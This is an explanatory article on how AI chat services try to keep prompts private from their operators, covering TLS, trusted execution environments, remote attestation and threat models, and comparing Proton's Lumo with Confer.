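# End-to-End Encrypted AI Chat Services: Architecture and Threat Models

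## What end-to-end encryption means when one end is an AI model

An end-to-end encrypted AI chat service is a chatbot whose operator cannot read what users type or what the model answers. The idea comes from messaging apps such as Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage, which use end-to-end encryption (E2EE) so that only the communicating endpoints, and no server between them, can read the content. A company that cannot read its users' messages cannot leak their contents in a data breach, hand them to a government or let an employee browse them. Since 2024, several companies have tried to offer the same protection for AI assistants. The method doesn't carry over easily, because a chatbot service has to compute an answer from each message as well as deliver it.

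### The path of a prompt

Suppose a user asks an ordinary chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lithium, which doctors mostly prescribe for bipolar disorder. The browser first opens a connection with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. The server has a public key, which anyone may know, and a private key, which it keeps secret. It signs its part of the opening exchange with the private key, and the browser checks the signature with the public key. Both sides use this exchange to compute a session key, a short-lived secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out. The session key then encrypts the question and, later, the answer.

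So the question crosses the café's Wi-Fi and the internet provider's cables as ciphertext, scrambled text that is useless without the key. But TLS reaches only as far as the machine that holds the other copy of the session key, and that machine is the operator's front end, the servers that accept connections and pass requests inward. The front end decrypts the question. From there on the operator's software has the plaintext: it can log it, run it through a misuse filter, attach the earlier turns of the chat and send the lot to a server with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. (The operator may encrypt these internal hops too, but it holds those keys.)

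The GPU server turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights, which are numbers fixed during training. Running a trained model on a prompt is called inference. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, states that inference requires direct access to the input and the weights and produces unencrypted output. The question about lithium is therefore readable in GPU memory while the model processes it.

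The operator then stores the exchange. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) report in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that services commonly collect chat logs by default and keep them on central servers, along with metadata such as timestamps, device type and region. The operator probably encrypts its disks. This protects the logs if someone steals a disk, but the operator can still read them because it has the key.

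Security engineers describe data as in transit on the network, at rest in storage, or in use while a processor works on it. An ordinary chatbot encrypts data in transit and usually at rest. Data in use, which the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) calls "the new frontier", can still be accessed by whoever controls the machine.

### Why a messenger can shut its servers out and an assistant cannot

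In an encrypted messenger, the sender's phone encrypts each message so that only a secret key on the recipient's phone can decrypt it. The company's server receives the ciphertext and an address, and passes the ciphertext on. Under the standard Knodel and colleagues describe, nobody else may learn anything about the message's content, not even its first letter or whether it contains a given word. A messaging server can work under this standard because it doesn't need to read a message to forward it.

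*Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, Celi and colleagues, 2023) is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. It defines an "end" as a system that sends or receives messages, which excludes every other machine on the path. Between the ends, it requires a service to provide confidentiality (no intermediate point can decrypt the content), integrity (nobody can change a message unnoticed), authenticity (each side can verify who the other is) and forward secrecy (someone who breaks into a device today cannot decrypt traffic they recorded last month). The draft expired without becoming a standard, but it states the ordinary meaning of the term well.

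A language model cannot answer the lithium question from its ciphertext alone, however capable the model is. If it could produce a relevant answer, the ciphertext would be leaking its content and the encryption would be broken. Either some machine on the model's side must hold a key and decrypt the question, or the computation must run under encryption.

This raises the question of who the other end is. If the operator counts as the recipient, then TLS to the operator's front end already satisfies the definition, and practically every chatbot on the web is end-to-end encrypted. That reading has some support, since Knodel and colleagues do not treat a platform as a third party when a user puts a question directly to that platform's cloud assistant. But it makes the term meaningless, because the company that E2EE was supposed to shut out becomes one of the ends. It also doesn't match how people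 use these products. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, users often treat assistants as personal tools, though the assistants belong to corporations that control access to the data.

The more useful reading treats the model as an end and its operator as an outsider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this goal as a channel that only the data's owner and the AI model can read. A model can't hold a key itself, so a computer has to hold it, and the operator normally runs that computer. "Private inference" is the neutral name for any arrangement that still prevents the operator from reading prompts or answers. Whether a service that does this with special hardware should be called E2EE is disputed, and *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, for one, calls the foundations of such services shaky.

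### Four responses

Designers have four options. They can run the model on the user's own device, so that the prompt never leaves it. They can encrypt only the stored history and let the server read each prompt. They can decrypt the prompt inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and treat the TEE as the second endpoint. A TEE is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine, whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the computer and its administrators. Finally, they can compute on the encrypted prompt without decrypting it.

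On-device models fit E2EE best. Knodel and colleagues judge them fully compatible with it, and Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, find them less concerning than AI features that need a company's servers. However, a model must be small to run on a phone. The core language model that Apple put on its devices in late 2024 has about three billion parameters, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. At four bits per parameter, three billion parameters take up 1.5 gigabytes of memory, and one trillion take up 500, which is more than any phone has. A phone can therefore summarise a message thread by itself, but many harder requests still go to a server. Devices also often store models in plaintext, as *Amulet* (2025) points out. An attacker can then extract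 the weights, so the owner of a proprietary model has a good commercial reason not to ship it. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, avoid this problem but still face the memory limit.

Encrypting the stored history changes only the last step of the prompt's path. The user's devices hold the key, and the server keeps ciphertext that it cannot read. This is an easy case for cryptography because a storage provider only has to copy bytes, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* notes. A later break-in would not expose earlier chats. However, the operator still sees each prompt when answering it, and the user must trust its claim that it keeps no copy.

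Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows computation on encrypted data, and at least one chatbot, Bel-0, uses it. It is the only approach that lets a remote server do the computation without having any plaintext. However, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes homomorphic encryption as often too slow for responsive language models, and TEEs as the more practical alternative. Most private inference services have therefore chosen TEEs.

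### How a TEE can serve as an endpoint

Most of these TEEs are confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others under a supervising program called the hypervisor, which can normally read all of the virtual machine's memory. Processor features such as AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX prevent this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that no other software can access, decrypts data as it comes in for processing, and encrypts it again on the way out. Language models run mostly on GPUs, so these need protection too. Recent NVIDIA GPUs support this, and the protected software on the main processor encrypts the prompt again before sending it to the GPU.

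None of this helps a user who cannot tell whether the shield is on. The user's app needs evidence from a machine that it has never seen and that a possible adversary runs. Remote attestation supplies it, roughly as follows:

1. The host loads the service's software into the TEE. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the software changes. This fingerprint is the measurement.
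2. The software inside the TEE generates a key pair and never lets the private key out.
3. The hardware writes a report with the measurement, the firmware version and the new public key, and signs it with a key buried in the chip. The chip maker has in turn signed a certificate for that buried key.
4. The user's app checks the signatures up to the chip maker's published root key and compares the measurement with the one it expects. Only then does it use the public key from the report to agree on a session key and send the prompt.

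The operator's front end now forwards ciphertext, as a messaging server does. The report must include the public key, because otherwise an operator could show a genuine report from one machine while routing the prompt to another. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that a valid signature alone proves only that a TEE somewhere produced the report. The design is pointless without attestation. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry group that promotes the technology, does not apply the term "confidential computing" to confidential virtual machines that nobody attests.

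It also matters who checks the attestation evidence. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* separates the "verifier", which appraises the evidence, from the "relying party", which acts on the result. In a chat service, the relying party is the user's app. If the operator runs the verifier and the app accepts its verdict, the user still has to trust the operator.

A measurement identifies software but does not show whether it is trustworthy. A program that emails every prompt to the operator still has a valid measurement. To let people inspect the code behind a measurement, the operator can publish the source with a reproducible build, a build process that lets anyone turn that code into the same binary, bit for bit. An outsider can then run the build, compute the measurement and compare it with the service's. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that publishing the code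 is not enough, because if one party alone controls the build, the others cannot be sure that it added nothing during the process.

Few users will rebuild the software to check it, and an operator might serve a malicious version to one journalist and a clean one to everybody else. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only record of released software, makes this harder to hide. The app connects only to TEEs whose measurements are in the log, so the operator would have to publish the malicious version's measurement to target the journalist. The log works only if outsiders monitor it and compare the copies they receive to check that everyone is shown the same log.

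ANSSI's paper argues that users can never meaningfully attest a "confidential service", meaning one that the provider controls and many users share. AI chat services fit this description, since the user wrote none of the software. Reproducible builds and transparency logs are meant to answer this objection by letting experts check the software on everyone's behalf. How well they answer it depends on how much of the system the measurement covers. Measurements mostly describe the state at launch, so they don't reflect a later exploit, and the host may be able to add unmeasured memory pages after startup. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, concludes that every unmeasured input and missing check can become a vulnerability.

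The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the privacy claim to hold. For a messenger, it consists of the phone, its operating system and the app, which the messaging company itself writes. A TEE-based chatbot adds the server's processor and GPU, their firmware, the operating system inside the virtual machine, the inference software and the tools that built it. According to Knodel and colleagues, the guarantees of encryption and TEEs are not simply interchangeable, because widely used encryption relies on mathematical problems that have withstood decades of scrutiny, while TEEs rely on hardware designs in which researchers keep finding flaws.

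### Seven adversaries

ANSSI sorts attackers on confidential computing into tenants, malicious administrators, physical attackers and manufacturers. For a chat service, the list should also include eavesdroppers, the operator's power to change the software, and the state's power to compel the operator. The last two belong there because the users at risk do not run the code.

- A network eavesdropper, such as a Wi-Fi owner or an agency that taps cables, can record traffic. TLS already hides the content. It does not hide the addresses, timing and sizes of the packets.
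- An insider at the operator, or an intruder in its servers, can read memory, logs and databases in an ordinary service. Against a TEE this person still controls the host and its hypervisor, and can feed the protected machine hostile inputs or switch it off, but finds only encrypted memory. This is the adversary that TEEs are chiefly for. Even so, ANSSI considers them too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.
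- An operator that ships altered software can leak prompts from inside the TEE, where memory encryption is no obstacle, or from the app before it encrypts anything. Attestation, reproducible builds and transparency logs make such a change detectable. They do not make it impossible.
- A court or government can demand whatever the operator holds, which for an ordinary chatbot means the stored chats. If the operator holds only ciphertext, the authority can try to order a change to the system instead, and the operator then becomes the one shipping altered software. In February 2025 reports emerged that the British government had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups.
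- Someone with physical access to the machine can tap the wires between processor and memory, chill memory chips to read their contents, or attach devices.
- The chip maker, or someone in its supply chain, can plant a flaw or copy the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys an attacker can forge a report for a machine that has no protection at all. ANSSI puts in this category anyone powerful enough to coerce the suppliers.
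- Another customer on the same hardware has a virtual machine next door and no right to look into its neighbour. This customer can still try side channels, which leak information through timing, power or memory behaviour instead of through the content itself, for example by measuring how the neighbour's work slows down a shared cache.

One company can be several of these at once. For example, an operator that owns its data centre employs the insiders, ships the software and has physical access to the servers.

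The sources disagree about whether confidential computing should protect against physical attacks. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium included memory extraction and bus monitoring among the attacks it should address, and excluded only long, invasive attacks such as scraping chips. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. The Consortium's 2026 paper is closer to ANSSI's position, acknowledging that the technology does not stop all physical attacks and depends partly on the data centre's own security. Users, however, cannot verify the data centre. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) points out that attestation reports contain no information about who hosts the machine. A genuine chip on an attacker's premises can therefore return the same measurement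 as one in a guarded data centre.

### Confidentiality is not the only property at stake

Keeping the content confidential is different from keeping the user anonymous. If the lithium question travels encrypted from a logged-in account to a TEE, the operator cannot read it but knows who sent it, when, and roughly how long it was. If the user instead sends the question to an ordinary chatbot through a relay that hides their address, the operator can read it but does not know who sent it, unless the text identifies them. Knodel and colleagues warn in their IETF draft that metadata is often as sensitive as the messages themselves.

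Integrity of answers means that the reply comes unaltered from the promised software and model. Without it, an operator could substitute a cheaper model or insert an advertisement. Integrity does not mean that the medical advice is correct. A TEE protects code as well as data, so it can offer some assurance about the computation, but the Confidential Computing Consortium notes that homomorphic encryption alone does not show that the server performed the correct operations.

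Keeping model weights secret protects the model's owner. *SpliTEE* (2026), a proposal for faster private inference, treats hiding the weights from the user as a separate goal, which remote hosting largely achieves. The same TEE can protect both prompts and weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the two protections as independent. In one design they describe, only the TEE can decrypt the weights, but the user's encryption ends at the service provider, which decrypts each prompt and passes it on. The provider can therefore read every chat, even though the system uses confidential computing with attestation.

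## Proton Lumo, which encrypts stored chats but reads prompts to answer them

Proton is a Swiss company best known for its encrypted email service, Proton Mail. It launched the chatbot Lumo in July 2025, and by June 2026 Proton counted more than 10 million users. Lumo encrypts stored chats with keys that only the user can unlock, but an ordinary server without a TEE reads each prompt to answer it.

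Proton calls its encryption of stored Lumo chats "zero-access encryption", a term it also uses for email. When somebody writes from Gmail to a Proton Mail user, the message reaches Proton's server as readable text. The server scans it for spam, encrypts it with the recipient's public key and stores the ciphertext, which Proton cannot decrypt. Proton describes zero-access encryption in general as protection for data at rest, which it combines with end-to-end encryption to cover the other steps. The term therefore applies only to the stored copy, and Proton may have been able to read the text before it was encrypted.

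### The trip to the model and back

Proton published a description of Lumo's security model in August 2025. If a user asks Lumo the question about ibuprofen and lithium, the following happens:

1. The app fetches the model server's public key. This is a PGP key (PGP is a long-established format for public-key encryption), and it is static, meaning that every user's app uses the same one for every request.
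2. The app generates a fresh AES key for this one request. AES is a symmetric cipher, so the same key encrypts and decrypts. With it the app encrypts the question and the whole conversation so far, because the model server keeps nothing between requests.
3. The app encrypts the AES key with the model server's public key, adds a request ID and sends everything through TLS. The encryption is tied to the ID, so nobody can swap in a different message or answer unnoticed.
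4. Proton's front end removes the TLS layer. Behind it, a load balancer, Lumo's application server and some message queues pass the request along. They see only the inner ciphertext, for which they have no key.
5. The model server uses its private key to recover the AES key and decrypts the conversation. Proton's hardware now holds readable text.
6. The model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token is readable on the server until the server encrypts it with the same AES key and sends it back.
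7. Once the answer is complete, the server discards the request and keeps no log of it, according to Proton.

Only the model server can read the prompt, so far fewer machines have access to it than in an ordinary chatbot. The blog post *Exploring Proton Lumo's "Zero Access Encryption"* (2025) confirms the browser's part of this process. It reports network traffic containing encrypted prompts, separately encrypted tokens in the reply, and earlier turns of the chat sent again with each new message. Browser traffic cannot show what the server does with the messages after decrypting them.

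### The keys to the stored history

When the answer arrives, the user's device has a readable copy of both messages. The app encrypts them again for storage, this time with keys that the model server never gets. To open an old chat, the device works down a chain:

1. The account password unlocks the private half of the user's own PGP key pair.
2. That private key decrypts the Master Key, a symmetric key unique to the user.
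3. The Master Key decrypts the Conversation Keys.
4. The Conversation Keys decrypt the messages, the attachments and the conversation's metadata.

Proton's servers store the resulting ciphertext, and the browser caches a copy encrypted under the same scheme, so the cached chats on a stolen laptop can't be read without the password. Proton's servers never hold readable text during this process. The user is at both ends, so the stored history meets the ordinary definition of E2EE.

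Everything hangs on the password, as Proton acknowledges. A user can log in on a new device and read old chats there, so Proton presumably stores the encrypted keys as well, and a thief who copied them along with the chats could try to guess a weak password. (Confer, another private chatbot, derives its storage keys from passkeys instead.)

Proton's servers hold a prompt in readable form while the model answers it, but the copy stored in the encrypted history comes from the user's device. If the model server discards what it read, no readable copy remains there. A participant in the forum thread *Proton markets Lumo as "open source"* suspected a flaw, correctly noting that the text must be readable on Proton's servers but wrongly assuming that it moves from there into the encrypted history. The product page *Lumo* overstates the privacy by promising that the assistant "saves nothing on our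 servers", although by Proton's own technical account those servers store the encrypted chats.

An old chat also loses its protection from Proton when the user continues it. If the user reopens a chat from March and adds one line, the app decrypts the March conversation and sends all of it to the model server again.

### What Lumo 2.0 changed

Proton released Lumo 2.0 in June 2026 and described it as rebuilt "on a new architecture". The announcement repeats Proton's earlier privacy claims of zero-access encryption, no logs and European servers. Neither that announcement nor the later product posts collected in Releasebot's *Lumo Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which run to 17 November 2026, mention a trusted execution environment (TEE) or remote attestation. TechRadar's *Users no longer need to choose between powerful AI capabilities* likewise describes the new version as protecting stored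 chats and images with cryptography, but relying on Proton's promises to protect them during inference.

In October 2026 Proton added a workspace for drafting documents and code, and made the app convert documents to Word or PDF on the user's device. Proton decided against making the PDFs on a server because that would have sent unencrypted text to another machine. As a result, PDFs that users save straight to Proton's cloud storage are images, so their text can't be selected.

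The desktop app of November 2026 gives the model much more to read, through "connectors" that can search local files, Proton Mail, Google Drive and workplace tools. According to ICTjournal's *Proton étend son assistant IA Lumo au desktop* (2026), Proton applies zero-access encryption to connectors too and does not log their data. But the model has to read a bank statement to summarise it, so whatever a connector supplies to the model must be readable on the model server.

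### Past chats and future chats

How well Lumo protects a chat depends mostly on whether Proton has already stored it or the user has yet to type it. The table shows the result for each of the seven adversaries, with two rows for the insider because the result depends on which machine the insider reaches.

| Adversary | Chats already stored | New prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
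| Insider or intruder in the database or internal network | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Insider or intruder on a model server | Ciphertext, until the user continues the chat | Readable |
| Operator that ships altered software | Readable, if the altered app captures the keys | Readable |
| Court or government | Ciphertext | Readable, if it can make Proton record them |
| Someone with physical access | Ciphertext on the disks | Readable in the model server's memory |
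| Chip maker | Ciphertext, unless the flaw is in the user's device | Readable, if a flaw exposes the server's memory |
| Another customer on the same hardware | Ciphertext | Little risk, if Proton shares the machines with no other company |

An intruder on a model server can read prompts as they arrive. If the intruder also copies the server's static private key, anyone with that key who has recorded ciphertext inside Proton's network, between the front end and the model server, can decrypt every recorded request that used it, because the inner layer of encryption has no forward secrecy. Traffic recorded outside Proton's network is less useful to an eavesdropper, since modern TLS also encrypts it with session keys that both sides discard.

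Lumo offers the least protection against altered software. Proton could change the model server's program to save prompts, and the user's app would not detect the change because Lumo has no attestation to verify what the server runs. The app itself could also be altered. People who use Lumo in a browser run whatever code Proton's site sends them, and a malicious version could capture the password at the next login, exposing the entire chat history. Any encrypted service that runs in a browser has this weakness, including Proton Mail.

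A court that demands a user's stored chats would get only ciphertext. However, *Exploring Proton Lumo's "Zero Access Encryption"* notes that Proton could in theory be made to capture a particular user's new requests as the model servers decrypt them. Because each request includes the conversation so far, a court order to do this would also capture the earlier part of any chat the user continued. Attestation would at least give outsiders a chance to notice the recording.

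One advantage of Lumo over TEE services is that it doesn't rely on attestation, so an attacker who steals a chip maker's signing keys can't use them against it.

### Proton's defence and the critics' answer

Proton's main argument for letting the model server read prompts is practical. Its security description discusses homomorphic encryption as the way to keep text from the server, but reports experiments in which a reply took more than a day. A system that slow would have few users, so Proton believes it would protect few people.

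The feature request *Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference*, which a user posted on Proton's feedback forum, calls this a false dichotomy. It points to Confer, which runs its model in a TEE at ordinary speed, and asks Proton to do the same, with attestation. One commenter would also accept marketing that plainly states what Lumo leaves unprotected. The objection seems right to me as applied to Proton's document, which never discusses TEEs.

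A participant in another forum thread, *Introducing Lumo, the AI where every conversation is confidential*, notes that the alternative, a TEE service, also computes on plaintext. The participant considers TEE services safer than ordinary GPU servers, but says users still depend on a "pinky promise" that the operator has set up the protections correctly.

Proton's other arguments are about its own conduct and circumstances. The first is that it keeps no logs. If that is true, a model server holds no past prompts to steal or hand over, which is a large benefit. But nobody outside Proton can check the claim, and keeping no logs doesn't stop anyone from reading prompts as they arrive. TechRadar observes that Proton has kept its promises in the past, and Proton cites its ISO 27001 and SOC 2 certifications, for which auditors examine a company's security controls. Neither the track record nor the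 certifications show what happened to a particular prompt. Because users rely on Proton's staff and working methods, a dispute that ICTjournal reported in November 2026 is also somewhat relevant. Employees had complained of a climate of fear and worried about the use of AI in building security products. The chief executive, Andy Yen, apologised for some internal remarks and said that adopting AI would not come at the expense of security.

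Lumo uses open-weight models, so Proton can run them itself and need not forward prompts to another AI company. Proton also says that Lumo's code is open source and that anyone can therefore verify its privacy. Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, found public code only for the mobile and web apps. Proton had released neither the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) nor the routing software that chose which model answered. Proton replied that Lumo is not itself a model and that its privacy policy lists the open models it uses. Experts can use the app code to check how Lumo encrypts prompts and stored chats, but not whether the server keeps logs. Without attestation, even the complete server code would not show whether Proton keeps its no-logs promise.

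The last argument concerns location and ownership. Proton runs Lumo on its own European infrastructure under Swiss privacy law, and AlternativeTo's *Proton launches Lumo desktop on Windows, macOS, Linux* (2026) repeats the company's claim that this puts it beyond the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that US providers hold abroad. This matters more to a European company worried about American demands than to someone worried about Swiss or European ones. Proton itself has treated Swiss law as a risk. Digitec reported that, at Lumo's launch, the company said it would move its physical infrastructure out of Switzerland because of surveillance proposals there, starting with Lumo. In November 2026 it nevertheless announced a new cluster of AI chips in Switzerland. Laws and server locations can change, and users have no technical means of detecting such changes.

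### What the label "end-to-end encrypted" hides

Proton's security description acknowledges that encrypting messages to a model server does not fit the regular definition of end-to-end encryption (E2EE), and calls the arrangement "user-to-Lumo" encryption to avoid misunderstanding. Press coverage has often ignored this distinction. De Blasi (2026), in *Nova IA criptografada da Proton supera o Claude em teste interno*, describes Lumo 2.0 as having end-to-end encryption, and IT Security Guru (2026) conflates two separate concepts in the phrase "end-to-end, zero-access encryption".

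An Ars Technica article on Confer, as quoted in the forum thread *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did for messaging*, describes Lumo as another chatbot "offering E2EE" and calls the end result for the user "largely the same". That is a reasonable summary for stored chats but wrong for new prompts. Confer decrypts prompts inside a TEE that the user's app can check, while Lumo decrypts them on a server that Proton's administrators control and so does not offer private inference.

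The speed of a reply does not indicate who can read the prompt, because encrypting a few pages of text with AES takes far less than a second. Homomorphic encryption would slow a chatbot down, but neither Lumo nor Confer uses it. In the thread, the shared "E2EE" label misleads even people who follow the subject. One participant notes that both services claim to be E2EE and wonders why Confer is much faster, since they expect proper encryption to slow a chatbot down.

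## Confer, which encrypts prompts to a machine that proves what it runs

Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messenger Signal, launched the chatbot Confer in December 2025. Like Lumo, it stores chat histories that only the user can unlock, but it decrypts new prompts inside a TEE, and the user's browser checks what software the TEE runs before sending anything. Marlinspike compares ordinary chatbots to "a huge group chat" because the company stores the text and uses it for training and analysis. In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026), he says that only users can read their Confer chats and that he cannot.

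### Storage keys from a passkey

Confer's stored chats are protected by a passkey, a login credential that a device or password manager generates and keeps, whereas Lumo's depend on a password, which the user may choose badly. A passkey normally signs a random challenge from a website to prove that the user holds the passkey. The signature can't serve as an encryption key, because the website sees it and the challenge changes at every login. Confer therefore needs an optional feature of passkeys called the PRF (pseudorandom function) extension. *Encrypting Files with Passkeys and age* compares a pseudorandom function to a keyed hash.

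The passkey computes *s* = HMAC-SHA-256(*k*, *x*). Here *k* is a secret that belongs to the passkey, *x* is a value that the browser makes from the website's input, and *s* is a 32-byte result that looks random to anyone without *k*. The same passkey and input always give the same *s*. To open an old chat:

1. The user visits Confer's site and approves the login with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
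2. The passkey computes *s* and the browser hands it to Confer's page.
3. The page derives the encryption keys from *s*.
4. The page downloads the stored ciphertext and decrypts it on the user's device.

Confer's servers hold only the ciphertext. A thief who copies it can't decrypt it by guessing *s*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. A phishing site can't obtain *s* either, because the browser releases it only to pages from the domain where the user created the passkey. The weak point is instead wherever the passkey is stored. Someone who breaks into the user's password manager can read the chat history, and a user who loses the passkey may lose the history with it. Confer later began accepting recovery codes from people who couldn't set up a passkey.

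There were many such people at first, because the PRF extension is newer than passkeys. Users in the Hacker News discussion *Private Inference* quoted an error message requiring a recent version of Chrome, Firefox or Edge and a device with Face ID, Touch ID or Windows Hello. But Galaxus' *Confer is an AI chatbot with end-to-end encryption* reported that Windows Hello did not work and that Confer recommended the password manager 1Password or a YubiKey, a small hardware key. Bitwarden, another password manager, was a common obstacle. In the forum thread *Encryption key support for Confer.to / supporting PRF Encryption with Passkey storage*, a user with Chrome on Windows 11 found that Bitwarden saved a passkey without PRF, while a YubiKey worked on the same computer.

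### Making the measurement cover the whole disk

Confer answers prompts in a confidential virtual machine. According to openinertia's *Confer Image*, a public copy of the build code, the machine includes Ubuntu Linux, NVIDIA's drivers, the inference program vLLM and a Java runtime for the proxy, the program that accepts users' connections.

The hardware measures what it loads at launch, including the kernel (the core of Linux) and the kernel's command line, a short text of startup options. It does not measure the gigabytes of files on the disk, which include vLLM and the proxy. If the measurement covered nothing more, an operator could replace the proxy with a version that copies prompts and still show the expected measurement.

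Confer closes this gap with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks a disk against a single hash. The build tool cuts the disk image into blocks, typically 4,096 bytes each, and computes a 32-byte hash of each block. It packs 128 of these hashes into a new block, hashes that block, and repeats until one root hash remains. A 10-gigabyte disk image has about 2.6 million blocks, which need four levels of hash blocks. Changing one byte anywhere on the disk changes a hash at every level, including the root.

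Confer's build puts the root hash in the kernel command line, which the hardware measures. Whenever the running machine reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the hashes up to the root. If any hash doesn't match, the read fails. The measurement therefore commits the operator to every file in the image, even though the hardware never reads most of them.

The measurement doesn't automatically cover what the machine receives from elsewhere. The published list of contents includes no model, for example. If the weights come from a separate disk, the measured software has to check their hash, or the operator could swap the model unnoticed. A developer in the Privacy Guides forum thread *Confer*, who read the code with a language model's help, found that the proxy can forward requests to OpenAI, to the hosting company Together AI or to any other compatible address. Confer doesn't need to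 forward requests if vLLM runs in the same machine, but an auditor would have to check that the operator can't set the address from outside the measured image. Otherwise, the operator could send prompts elsewhere without changing the measurement.

A user's app also needs to know which measurement to expect. *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, notes that the expected values often come from a third party, with no way to audit their origin. Outsiders can compute them from the source code only if the build is reproducible. Two builds of the same code usually differ, because the build tools may record the time, arrange files in a different order or download a newer version of a library. Any such difference changes the root hash. Confer uses Nix, which fixes the exact version of every build tool, and mkosi, which assembles the disk image.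 According to the published description, third parties can rebuild every release in Confer's transparency log and get the same measurements.

### The handshake

Before the browser sends a prompt, it has to agree on session keys with the virtual machine and check the machine's attestation. Confer does both in one exchange. It uses Noise, a framework for building encrypted channels, in a form called Noise Pipes. Google DeepMind engineers described a similar combination in FOSDEM's *Attested Noise Protocol for Low-TCB Trusted Execution Environments* (2025), so the idea is not peculiar to Confer. The exchange works roughly like this:

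1. The proxy inside the virtual machine generates a key pair that it will use for many connections. It has the chip sign an attestation report that contains the measurement and identifies the public key.
2. The user's page generates a temporary key pair for this one connection and sends the public half.
3. The proxy generates a temporary key pair too. It replies with both of its public keys and the attestation report.
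4. The page checks the signature on the report against the chip maker's certificates.
5. The page checks that the report identifies the same long-term public key that the proxy used in the handshake.
6. The page checks that the measurement matches a signed release in the transparency log.
7. Both sides compute the session keys, and the page sends the encrypted prompt.

The session keys come from a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each side combines its own private key with the other's public key to reach the same secret. The page has a temporary private key *a*, and the proxy has a temporary private key *b* and a long-term one *c*. The matching public keys are *aG*, *bG* and *cG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The page computes *a*(*bG*) and *a*(*cG*), which equal the proxy's *b*(*aG*) and *c*(*aG*), and both sides hash these two secrets into the session keys. Someone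 who sees only the public keys cannot work out either secret.

Only a machine that holds *c* can compute the secret *acG*, so this secret ties the channel to the machine in the attestation report. The other secret, *abG*, provides forward secrecy because both sides delete *a* and *b* when the connection ends. An attacker who later extracts *c* can impersonate the machine but cannot decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Lumo's inner layer of encryption lacks forward secrecy.

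When a user continues a chat, the page sends the earlier turns to the model again, as Lumo's app does, so forward secrecy doesn't protect them.

A commenter on Hacker News observed that attestation would be useful even for a model on the user's own workstation. While the owner is out and chatting with it from a phone, an intruder could install spyware that reads the model's memory, and the owner would want to know before typing anything more.

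### Two attacks on paper

Suppose Confer's operator wants to read a prompt and puts its own server between the user and the virtual machine. The server generates a key pair with private key *m* and public key *mG*. It requests a genuine attestation report from the virtual machine, then sends the report to the user along with *mG*.

The signature is valid, since a real chip produced it. The measurement is in the log, since the virtual machine runs the published software. But the report identifies *cG* and the handshake contains *mG*, so the check in step 5 fails and the page disconnects before it sends the prompt. The operator can try to get around this in other ways:

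| What the operator's server sends | What stops it |
|---|---|
| A report it wrote itself, identifying *mG* | The signature check |
| The genuine report with the genuine key *cG* | The server lacks *c*, so it cannot compute *acG* or finish the handshake |
| A genuine report on a TEE that runs altered software and holds *m* | The measurement is not in the log |
| A report signed with stolen attestation keys | None of the three checks |

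The last row concerns hardware security, which a later section covers. The altered software in the row above leads to the second attack, in which the operator adds the altered version to the log.

Suppose a government orders Confer to collect prompts. Confer adds a few lines to the proxy that copy each prompt to an outside address, builds a new image, signs the release and publishes it in the log. The next time a user connects, all three checks succeed, because a genuine chip signs the report, the key in the report matches the handshake, and the log contains the measurement. The page therefore sends the prompt to the proxy, which copies it to the outside address.

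The log does leave evidence. Anyone who monitors it sees a new release and can ask for the source code. If Confer publishes the real source, a reader may spot the added lines. If it publishes a clean version instead, a rebuild produces a different measurement, and Confer's own signature is on the release that nobody can reproduce. If it publishes nothing, the gap itself is suspicious. Confer could limit the damage to one person by sending only that user's connections to the altered machine, but it would still need the public entry. (Outsiders would then learn that an attack was possible, though not who the victim was.)

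None of this recovers prompts that have already been collected. If an auditor takes three days to rebuild a release, the altered proxy can collect text during that time. An auditor may also miss a leak that looks like an ordinary bug. A client could refuse any release that has been in the log for less than, say, a week, which would give auditors time to report problems first but would also delay urgent security fixes by a week.

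One Hacker News commenter noted that the page must not accept every build in the log, since an outsider could publish a malicious one there. It must accept only builds signed with Confer's key, so users have to trust Confer's releases at least until somebody has audited them. The commenter thought Marlinspike's reputation gave Confer a strong reason to stay honest. That seems fair if Confer is acting freely, but its reputation protects users less against a secret court order or a thief who has the signing key.

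### The page that does the checking

These checks all run in JavaScript that Confer's web server sends to the browser. The server can send different code at each visit, so users have to rely on Confer itself to send code that performs the checks.

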